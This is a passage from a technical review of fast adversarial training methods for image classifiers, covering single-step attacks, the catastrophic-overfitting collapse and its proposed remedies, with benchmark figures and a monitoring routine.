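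Their claim that the method is "as effective as" PGD training is too strong by their own numbers. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best single-step run reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. Losing 4.6 points to save more than four fifths of the training time is still a good trade for many purposes. However, the random start doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Across three runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

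### Wider noise and stored starts

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes two changes to FGSM-RS. It draws the random start from a range wider than the perturbation bound, and it leaves out the clipping:

$$x' = x + u + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+u), y)\big), \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-k\varepsilon,\, k\varepsilon), \quad k > 1$$

The training images can therefore lie outside the perturbation bound. With *k* = 2 and a step of 8/255, a start of +11/255 and a positive gradient give a total change of +19/255. This is allowed because the bound restricts the attacker at test time, while the trainer can use any images that help. Without clipping, the changes no longer cluster at ±8/255. In this example, they spread evenly from −8/255 to +24/255 when the gradient is positive. The method needs the same compute and memory as FGSM-RS, and Pan and Yao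 measured 1.39 GB of memory for each on CIFAR-10.

FGSM-PGI (Jia and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random start with perturbations from earlier in training, so the single new step builds on previous ones. Over many epochs, this resembles a multi-step attack with its steps spread through the run. As in free training, the stored perturbations are out of date because the weights have since changed.

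Storing one perturbation for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 0.6 GB of extra memory at 32-bit precision. Pan and Yao measured a peak of 2.54 GB for FGSM-PGI, which is 1.15 GB more than for FGSM-RS and close to the size of two such arrays. On Tiny-ImageNet, the peak was 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for FGSM-RS. For full ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, a single array would take about 770 GB, so the perturbations would have to be stored on disk or in main memory, probably at lower precision.

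### Changing the loss

A single-step attack is weaker than PGD, and some methods compensate by getting more out of each perturbed image. NuAT (Sriramanan and colleagues, 2021) has the same structure as the TRADES loss, but it measures the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs with a nuclear norm:

$$L\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(X+\delta) - f_\theta(X)\big\|_*$$

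*X* is a whole batch, so the difference is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm, written ‖·‖\*, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For a given total squared change, it is smallest when the attack shifts every image's outputs in the same direction, which leaves only one nonzero singular value. Shifts in many different directions make it larger, by a factor of up to √10 with ten classes. The penalty thus encourages outputs that stay steady around each image and discourages shifts that vary in direction across the batch.

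Each NuAT update needs a forward and backward pass for the clean images, another for the perturbed images, and a third for the attack. By the count used for PGD, this is about 8 units per update, compared with 5 for FGSM-RS. The measured times for 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 are in a similar ratio, at 49 minutes for NuAT and 32 minutes for FGSM-RS.

LIET, published in 2025, removes label information during training to prevent another side effect of the attack. The FGSM formula contains the correct label *y*, so a network can in principle pick up the label from the pattern of the perturbation and ignore the picture. LIET uses almost no extra memory (1.40 GB) and took 43 minutes in Pan and Yao's test. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 50.0%, half a point below that of PGD training with averaging. Pan and Yao are two of LIET's four inventors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

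GradAlign, AAER and ELLE also add terms to the loss, mainly to prevent the collapse of single-step training.

### Recomputing only the layers that change

The methods so far mostly save compute by taking fewer full attack steps. Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, keep all the steps and reduce the computation in each one. As an attack converges, successive steps change the image less and less, and the network's activations barely change. In a normally trained ResNet-18, the relative change in activations at the seventeenth layer fell from 47% to 12% over the first few steps, while at the first layer it was never much above 1%. Adversarially trained networks showed even smaller changes.

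The method stores each layer's previous input and output. At the next attack step it compares the new input $a_t$ with the old one:

$$\frac{\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|} \ge \rho$$

If the condition holds, the layer computes a new output; otherwise, the network reuses the stored one. A threshold ρ of zero gives normal PGD, and a higher threshold skips more layers.

When an attack reuses a layer's stored output, automatic differentiation returns a zero gradient because the stored value no longer depends on the current pixels. Hou and colleagues replace the zero with an approximation. They multiply the gradient at the stored output by the layer's transposed weights, as if the layer had just computed that output. In their tests, this made the attack much stronger with little extra compute.

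Stopping PGD early is a special case of this scheme, in which every layer runs up to some step and none runs afterwards. The best layer-by-layer schedule is therefore at least as good as the best stopping point. The threshold rule doesn't have this guarantee, because it is only a quick way to find a reasonable schedule among the 2¹⁸⁰ possible with ten steps and 18 layers.

For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs, so the attack was imprecise and took little computation at first, then became full PGD by the end. They tried several rates of decay, and the middle one brought the threshold down to about 0.027 by the halfway point. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, then recovered. The network's best clean and robust accuracy nearly matched that of PGD training, with less than 30% of the computation.

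The 30% figure counts full-precision operations during the attack, and the saving in total arithmetic may be much smaller. As the algorithm is written, the backward pass of every attack step still multiplies by the transposed weights at every layer, including layers skipped in the forward pass. If the 30% applies only to the forward computation, a PGD-10 update would take 3 units for the attack's forward passes, 10 for its backward passes and 3 for the weight update. The total would be 16 units, about 70% of the original 23. Comparing and storing the activations also takes time and memory, so the actual speedup has to be measured.

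### Choosing the step size from curvature

FGSM-RS and N-FGSM keep the step size fixed during training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it according to how sharply the loss curves, using gradients already computed during training.

Let *g* be the pixel gradient at the random start, *p* the vector of its signs, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is roughly quadratic, then after a step of size α in the direction *p* it is

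$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\, g^{\top}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^{\top}Hp$$

When the loss curves downwards, so that $p^{\top}Hp$ is negative, it peaks at $\alpha^* = -g^{\top}p / p^{\top}Hp$. Computing *H* directly would be far too expensive, but the change in the gradient over one step gives the needed information. If *g′* is the pixel gradient at the perturbed image, then *g′* ≈ *g* + α*Hp*. Substituting this gives

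$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio *v* compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is a straight line, *v* is 1 and there is no reason to stop. If the slope has halved, *v* is 0.5 and the peak is one more step away.

If the backward pass for the weight update continues to the pixels, it also yields *g′* with little extra computation, as in free training. By then it is too late to change the current attack, so SORA applies the result to the next batch. This assumes that curvature is similar from one batch to the next, and a running average of *v*, the only extra quantity the method stores, smooths out the differences.

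In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and limits the resulting α\* to twice the perturbation bound. At a bound of 8/255, α\* is 5.1/255 when *v* is zero, 10.2/255 when *v* is 0.5, and the maximum of 16/255 when *v* is above about 0.68. SORA then draws a separate step between zero and α\* for each pixel value, which keeps the perturbations varied. It does not clip the resulting perturbation to ±ε.

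On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so the curvature estimate had little to do. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, where the step size kept changing. These are the results for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, at a bound of 8/255:

| Method | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: AutoAttack |
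|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The margin on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, is modest for robustness and larger for clean accuracy. The PathMNIST gap is striking, but it depends partly on how the methods were compared. The other methods ran with the best settings from earlier work, while SORA used one set of settings everywhere. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for several competitors, but found either none that worked on PathMNIST or ones that did noticeably worse on other datasets. For someone with compute for only one run on an unfamiliar dataset, a method that works without tuning is more useful than its average ranking suggests.

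An ablation on PathMNIST suggests that the curvature estimate is the most important component. Removing it cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random sampling of steps made almost no difference. Comparing the same two gradients can also reveal problems early. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between *g* and *g′* began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

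### Training without pixel gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, remove the attack from training. Their method applies to networks built from affine layers (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) and ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. For any particular input, ReLU has the same effect as subtracting one component from the vector:

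$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^{\top})\,z$$

The unit vector *v* points along the negative part of *z*. For *z* = (3, −4, −3), *v* is (0, −0.8, −0.6), and the subtraction leaves (3, 0, 0). The method is named after Householder reflections, which flip a vector across a plane and have a similar formula.

Applying this at every ReLU separates the network into a fixed affine part and a correction that depends on the input. In a network with *L* affine layers, the correction acts along at most *L* − 1 directions. Johnson and Rim propose that small adversarial perturbations work mainly through these directions. Their network for MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, has only seven such directions in a 784-dimensional input space. Removing those seven from AutoAttack's perturbations reduced the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it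 only to 25.4%.

Training finds the corresponding directions in the network's output. At each layer ℓ, the method takes the difference between the values after and before ReLU and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result, $\phi_\ell$, is a shift in the class scores. The loss then penalises the network if such a shift would change its prediction:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} L\big(f_\theta(x) + \gamma\,\phi_\ell,\; \hat y(x)\big)$$

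Here $\hat y(x)$ is the network's predicted class probabilities for the clean image, and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty requires extra partial forward passes, followed by a single backward pass to the weights.

An epoch of the new method took 12.7 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics card. An epoch of PGD training took about 5.4 seconds plus 2.65 for each attack step, so the new method takes as long as PGD training with 2.8 steps. That is 8.7 times faster than the 40-step training common on MNIST, but slower than a single-step method, which took 7.8 seconds. The timing excludes model selection, in which Johnson and Rim trained networks from 25 random initialisations and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

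They measured accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 bound relative to the length of the image vector, so 0.02 means a change of 2% of that length:

| Relative ℓ2 bound | No defence | Householder method | PGD-3 training | PGD-40 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

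Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step PGD training up to a bound of 0.020. But at that bound, each defended network correctly classifies fewer than 40 more of the 10,000 test images than the undefended network does. The results at larger bounds are more informative. There, the method clearly makes the network more robust, but three-step PGD training does considerably better for almost the same time per epoch. The gap is wider still under an ℓ∞ attack with a bound of 0.1, where their method reaches 70.1% accuracy and three-step PGD training reaches 86.5%.

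The method is weaker at larger bounds because its directions describe the network close to the clean image, and a larger perturbation switches enough ReLUs on or off to make that description inaccurate. The directions also show where the outputs are sensitive, which isn't always where the nearest wrong label lies. Larger networks are harder to train this way because the number of partial passes grows with depth, which adds computation. Johnson and Rim point out that one sweep through the layers could share much of that work, but their timings don't include this improvement, and they have tested the method only on MNIST.

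## Preventing the sudden collapse of single-step training

Most of the attacks that need less compute take a single gradient step, and training with them can end in catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues named in 2020. The collapse is easy to miss because the network gets better at classifying images from its own training attack as it becomes defenceless against stronger ones. Several remedies work, but they differ widely in how much compute they need, and some work only at the settings their inventors tuned.

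### What the collapse looks like

The closest look at this collapse is in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* by Chao Pan, who also co-wrote *FastAT Benchmark*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a bound of 8/255. On 1,000 held-out images, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network still appeared to resist FGSM. The collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 across three random seeds.

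Checkpoints saved every 25 updates showed that the sharp fall takes about 75 updates, or a fifth of an epoch. Pan also compared the last healthy checkpoint with the next one, saved 100 updates later:

| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 updates later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks change the image in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Someone who logs only clean accuracy would see a seven-point improvement.

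The collapsed network shows gradient masking, which means that its gradients no longer lead to the images that fool it. Short iterative attacks can miss these images too. After the collapse, the network had a robust accuracy of 86% against three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke its defense.

About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 updates before the median image, and the network had classified these images by narrower margins from the start.

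The risk of collapse grows with the perturbation bound. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 in 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

Longer training also raises the risk of collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained with a random start at 8/255, planning 100 epochs for each of 25 seeds. Every run collapsed before epoch 70.

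Larger networks may collapse sooner. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a ResNet-18 collapsed at epoch 23 and a WideResNet-28-10 at epoch 15. They also showed that extra attack steps do not always prevent collapse. At a bound of 16/255, PGD training collapsed whenever each step was 12/255 or larger, regardless of the number of steps.

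### When the loss stops being linear

FGSM finds the strongest perturbation if the loss is linear inside the bound. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with *gradient alignment*, the cosine between the pixel gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

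In one FGSM training run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the longer one.

The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find an equivalent filter in deep networks.

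Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied. They ran PGD training but set every pixel change to ±8/255 before training on the image. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then reduced the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, the average size of a change with a random start. With early stopping, this reached 45.4% without any randomness, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for full-size FGSM. The smaller perturbation seems to explain most of the benefit, because a linear estimate of the loss is more accurate close to the image.

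Lost linearity explains how FGSM fails. It doesn't explain why training would lead the network into that state.

### A shortcut through the perturbation

An FGSM perturbation can reveal the label of an image. He et al. argue that this leads to the collapse because the network comes to rely on the perturbation more than on the image, which they call self-fitting. LIET therefore removes label information during training.

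To test the idea, they gave each image a random label, computed an FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted it. A network that has not collapsed should do so less than 10% of the time, because the attack pushes the prediction away from the label. After the collapse, the figure reached about 40% at a bound of 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255, because the network had come to treat the perturbation as a cue for the label used to compute it.

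Much of the network's ability to classify FGSM images depended on one channel of the first layer. Removing the channel with the highest variance cut the ResNet-18's accuracy on these images from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. The network still had almost no resistance to PGD. When He and colleagues continued training after the removal, the network regained robustness for some epochs and then collapsed again.

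Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this cue with a backdoor in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the network later predicts a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues looked for such a pattern by averaging the FGSM directions within each class, and added a loss term that discourages perturbations from matching their class average. At 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained with a random start and this term finished with 21.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with zero without the term.

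That result supports the idea that the perturbations for each class share a pattern, but the pattern must be faint, because the ten classes overlap completely in plots of the perturbations from a collapsed network. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as overfitting to a weak trigger.

Other researchers have counted the images on which the attack backfires. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call a training example abnormal if the FGSM step lowers its loss:

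$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta+\delta),y\big) < L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),y\big)$$

Here η is the random start and δ is the step. In a run at 16/255, a few such examples appeared well before the collapse. Their number was 19 times higher in the epoch of the collapse and about 66 times higher in the next. According to Lin and colleagues, training on abnormal examples distorts the network further, which creates more of them. However, leaving them out of training only delayed the collapse, so they are probably not its only cause.

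Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*. After the collapse, adding the FGSM perturbation made the network correctly classify most of the images that it misclassified without an attack.

### Drift that barely changes the training loss

Pan explains the collapse in terms of the weights. For 12 checkpoints around the collapse, Pan interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current weights and measured training loss and PGD-10 accuracy along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% on every path, but PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% on the six paths ending at checkpoints after the collapse.

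If the loss hardly changes in a certain direction, gradient descent does little to correct the weights along it, so random noise from the training batches can move them far. Averaging the weights over many updates cancels much of this random movement. In the run described above, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse.

The protection from averaging weights is often temporary. Pan examined the logs of 11 benchmark runs on CIFAR-10 in which the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights did not collapse in seven of them, and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs Pan could check.

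### Where the explanations fit together, and where they don't

Several of these accounts describe the same state with different measurements. When gradients change direction over a short distance, a full-size step can lower the loss, which makes the example abnormal. Self-fitting may explain why training tends toward that state, and weight drift may explain why it stays there.

Accounts differ on what the perturbation does after the collapse. Pan describes the attack as having no effect, so that the network in practice trains on clean images. The random-label test is strong evidence against this, especially at 16/255. The perturbation clearly still carries information that the network uses, even if it no longer works as an attack.

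Researchers also disagree about whether the collapse lowers the training loss. A network whose accuracy on FGSM images rises from about 50% to 99% should have a much lower loss, which fits a shortcut better than aimless drift. Pan measured a change of only 7.5%, but the training used label smoothing of 0.4, which assigns part of the target probability to wrong classes and may have hidden some of the change. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below roughly 1.5, while uniform guessing gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is nearly a fifth of that range. Pan also concedes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction, which weakens the comparison with random noise.

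It is also unclear how much of the network is involved. He and colleagues found one dominant channel, and Zhao and colleagues found a small number of unusually large weights. When Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the healthy level of 40.9%. These findings are compatible, because a single channel may be enough to detect the perturbation even though the loss of robustness spreads across many layers. Consistent with this, removing that channel didn't restore resistance to PGD either.

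The recovery experiments are more consistent. Li and colleagues found that a few updates with PGD can restore a collapsed network. They also saw runs with a random start collapse and recover within a few batches, which an epoch-by-epoch log would miss. Zhao and colleagues restored robustness with one epoch of training on clean images, but the collapse tended to return. Robustness is evidently easy to restore, at least soon after a collapse, but can easily be lost again with further single-step training. A lasting remedy therefore requires changing the training loss or attack, or continuing to check for another collapse.

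### Stopping on a PGD check

The simplest procedure is to measure PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after each epoch, save the best checkpoint, and stop when that accuracy collapses. With 1,000 images, the check takes about 9% as much arithmetic as an FGSM epoch on CIFAR-10. Many training scripts already include this check to choose the final model.

Early stopping keeps a collapsed model from being deployed, but the saved model may have had too little training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, plain FGSM with early stopping reached 36.4% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for PGD-10 training. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10.

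Early stopping can also lower clean accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255, the best checkpoint before the collapse had a clean accuracy of 54.7%, while runs with a penalty that prevented the collapse reached about 74%. Early stopping is a useful safeguard in every run, but it is a poor substitute for a stable method when the collapse comes early.

### Falling back on PGD for a few updates

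Li and colleagues keep the run going by switching attacks:

1. Train with random-start FGSM.
2. Every 20 updates, measure PGD accuracy on a random batch of validation images.
3. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 points since the previous check, use PGD-10 for the next 20 updates.
4. Check again and return to FGSM unless accuracy has dropped by another 10 points.

On CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower, the threshold is 5 points. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a PreActResNet-18 under 50-step PGD. The method in the third row uses the fallback procedure for 70 epochs with a training bound of 4/255, then finishes with fewer than ten epochs of PGD training at 8/255.

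| Training method | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, 30 epochs | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM with PGD fallback | 48.4% | 28 minutes |
| FGSM with fallback, then PGD | 53.1% | 41 minutes |
| PGD with early stopping | 51.7% | 166 minutes |

Ending with PGD was most effective. Results were similar on a WideResNet-34-10, where it reached 55.1% accuracy in about four hours, compared with 54.1% in nearly 17 hours for PGD training. Part of the gain came from the smaller initial bound, which also raised the PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 to 52.1%. These figures come from PGD tests, so they would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

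The detection rule compares each reading only with the previous one, so it can miss a slow decline or stop the fallback before the network has recovered. Its small random batches also make the readings noisy. With 128 images and a true accuracy near 45%, chance alone would produce a ten-point drop about once in 20 checks, or roughly once per epoch on CIFAR-10. Using the same few hundred images every time and comparing each reading with the best so far would address both problems.

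Checking every 20 FGSM updates also adds about a fifth to the compute, because each check takes about as much arithmetic as 21 forward passes and the 20 updates take as much as 100.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big]$$

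Reducing this penalty requires double backpropagation, because the optimiser has to compute how the weights affect a gradient. This made training about three times slower than with FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at bounds up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs.

Lin and colleagues designed a cheaper penalty, AAER, to suppress abnormal examples. If *n* of the *m* images in a batch are abnormal, the penalty is

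$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big[\lambda_2\,\Delta L_{\text{abn}} + \lambda_3\max\big(\Delta z_{\text{abn}} - \Delta z_{\text{norm}},\,0\big)\Big]$$

$\Delta L_{\text{abn}}$ is the average amount by which the attack lowers the loss on abnormal examples. $\Delta z$ is the average squared change in the class scores during the attack, calculated separately for abnormal and normal examples. The method reuses the outputs of the attack and training passes, so it needs no extra backward pass.

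All three parts of the penalty contributed in an ablation at 16/255. Using only the score changes gave 9.8% robust accuracy, compared with 23.9% for the full penalty. Using only the count of abnormal examples gave zero, probably because a count changes in jumps and so provides no gradient to train on. The count works as a multiplier that strengthens the other terms when abnormal examples become common.

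Lin and colleagues compared the penalties on the same graphics card with a PreActResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is again under 50-step PGD, after 30 epochs:

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 11.0 | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS with AAER | 11.2 | 46.1% | 23.9% |
| N-FGSM | 11.0 | 47.9% | 27.1% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 11.2 | 48.3% | 28.2% |
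| GradAlign | 36.1 | 47.8% | 27.9% |
| PGD-2 | 16.4 | 45.3% | 24.3% |
| PGD-10 | 59.1 | 50.7% | 29.3% |

AAER prevents FGSM-RS from collapsing at the larger bound and adds almost no training time. N-FGSM, which uses wider noise without clipping, provides most of this benefit without a penalty term. Adding AAER to N-FGSM helps more at 32/255, where N-FGSM alone averaged 8.3% with large differences between runs and the combination reached 13.0%.

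The results of both penalties depend on their settings. Lin and colleagues changed λ₂ and λ₃ between datasets and bounds, with λ₂ ranging from 1.5 to 8.5. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM with AAER averaged 8.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 18.8% for N-FGSM alone. GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255, but Lin and colleagues measured 27.9% accuracy at that bound. Different penalty weights or training schedules could explain the disagreement.

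ELLE (Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 2024) is another regulariser for local linearity, intended to be more efficient. In the same benchmark, its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures, so training with ELLE still needs to be monitored for collapse.

Zhao and colleagues propose a penalty on unusually large weights. In each convolutional layer, the penalty grows exponentially once a weight's distance from the layer's average magnitude exceeds about ten times that average. At 16/255, all three runs with a random start remained stable and finished with 22.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 15.7% under AutoAttack. In a separate test with ordinary training, the penalty increased the running time from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. The small increase in running time is attractive, but the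 method is recent and needs independent tests.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy uses the weight average that many training recipes already maintain. After epoch *t*, let $p_t$ be the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights on 1,000 validation images. The rule compares it with the best accuracy so far:

$$g_t = \max_{s\le t} p_s - p_t, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \bar\theta \;\;\text{if}\;\; g_t > 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

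Here θ denotes the current weights and $\bar\theta$ their exponential moving average. The rule allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. If the best accuracy was 55% and the latest is 46%, the nine-point gap triggers a reset, and training continues from the averaged weights.

Pan used earlier logs to set the threshold at a fall of eight points. Accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, but it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of each observed collapse.

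The reset needs an average that stays robust, so Pan combined it with a loss designed for that purpose:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(z_c,y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\|Z_c-Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss with label smoothing. The vectors $z_c$ and $z_a$ are an image's class scores before and after the attack, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ contain the scores for a batch of *B* images. The middle term is the nuclear-norm penalty from NuAT, and the last term keeps each image's scores stable. Training gradually increases the weights γ and *m*, up to 4.0 and 2.5 on CIFAR-10.

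Each update needs three forward passes, one each for the attack, the clean images and the perturbed images. A full run took 1.05 hours. The strongest methods with two forward passes took 0.7 to 0.8 hours, and PGD training took about two hours.

| Setup on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pan's loss without resets, four runs | two runs averaging 50.7%; 7.6% and 7.5% in the others |
| Reset after an 8-point fall, four runs | 50.2%, 50.4%, 50.6%, 50.6% |
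| Reset after a 10-point fall, one run | 7.9% |
| Reset at epoch 18 regardless of accuracy, one run | 50.0% |
| Plain FGSM with resets, one run | 38.3% |

The four runs with the eight-point rule averaged 50.45%, almost the same as PGD training with weight averaging, at 50.49%. Without the rule, training with the same loss collapsed in half the runs. The rule may not account for all of this improvement, because it triggered a reset in only one of the four runs. Another seed that had collapsed without the rule did not collapse with it, even though no reset occurred. Pan notes that adding measurements changes the sequence of random numbers and can change which seeds collapse.

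The comparison between thresholds is therefore better evidence than the average. Two runs with the same seed were identical through epoch 18. The eight-point rule then triggered at the first bad epoch and training recovered, while the ten-point rule triggered one epoch later and failed because the average had already deteriorated. Resetting at a fixed epoch also worked, which suggests that the recovery came from restoring the average and not from a side effect of the check.

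The main limit of these resets appears in plain FGSM training, where the weight average survives the initial collapse but later deteriorates too, so resets return the network to progressively worse weights. With no cap on resets, the rule triggered 68 in 100 epochs. Training ended at 38.3%, little better than the 37.3% that plain FGSM achieves with weight averaging in the benchmark.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached 27.15% and 20.47%, the best results among the single-step methods in Pan's comparison. No reset occurred in those runs, so these results are due to the loss. Pan had to retune γ and *m* for these datasets. With the γ used for CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

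All these tests used ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18. Four successful runs are also too few to establish reliability, since Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%. The validation check can also fail. In one unguarded run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% while test accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.6%. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation distribution, which is surprising because the validation images were kept out of training.

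### A monitoring routine

The following routine combines the most useful checks for a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255. No published experiment has tested them all together, so the thresholds are starting points.

1. **Prepare a fixed test.** Set aside 1,000 training images and fix the random starts for PGD-10. Maintain a weight average and save a checkpoint of the current weights after every epoch.
2. **Check the attack direction often.** Every 50 updates, compute the FGSM and PGD-10 perturbations for the same 128 held-out images and record their cosine. In Pan's runs, it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 updates before robustness dropped. This should give at least four readings as the problem develops, for about 9% more compute than FGSM training alone.
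3. **Record three accuracies after every epoch.** Measure clean, FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy on all 1,000 images. Investigate if PGD-10 accuracy is more than eight points below its best, or if FGSM accuracy rises while PGD-10 accuracy falls. A sudden rise in clean accuracy also needs an explanation, unless the learning rate has just dropped.
4. **Test the average before using it.** Networks with batch normalisation store running statistics of their activations, and these may not match the averaged weights. Recompute them on a few thousand training images first, since Pan's averaged networks otherwise performed at chance level. Reset only if the average is still close to the best PGD-10 accuracy, and otherwise return to the last healthy checkpoint.
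5. **Change the attack after a collapse.** Use PGD-10 for at least 20 updates and check that robustness is stable before returning to the single-step attack. If the collapse recurs, finish the run with PGD or restart with N-FGSM.
6. **Run AutoAttack on the chosen checkpoint.** Use images that played no part in training or checkpoint selection. In Pan's misleading run, clean test accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 79% to 81% in the healthy runs, so an unusually accurate robust model deserves extra suspicion.

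## Choosing a fast method by robustness, time and memory

Several single-step methods can finish a run without collapsing, so the choice among them depends on which gives the most robustness for the time and memory available. The best evidence comes from the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao released in April 2026. It runs 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in a single codebase.

### How the benchmark works

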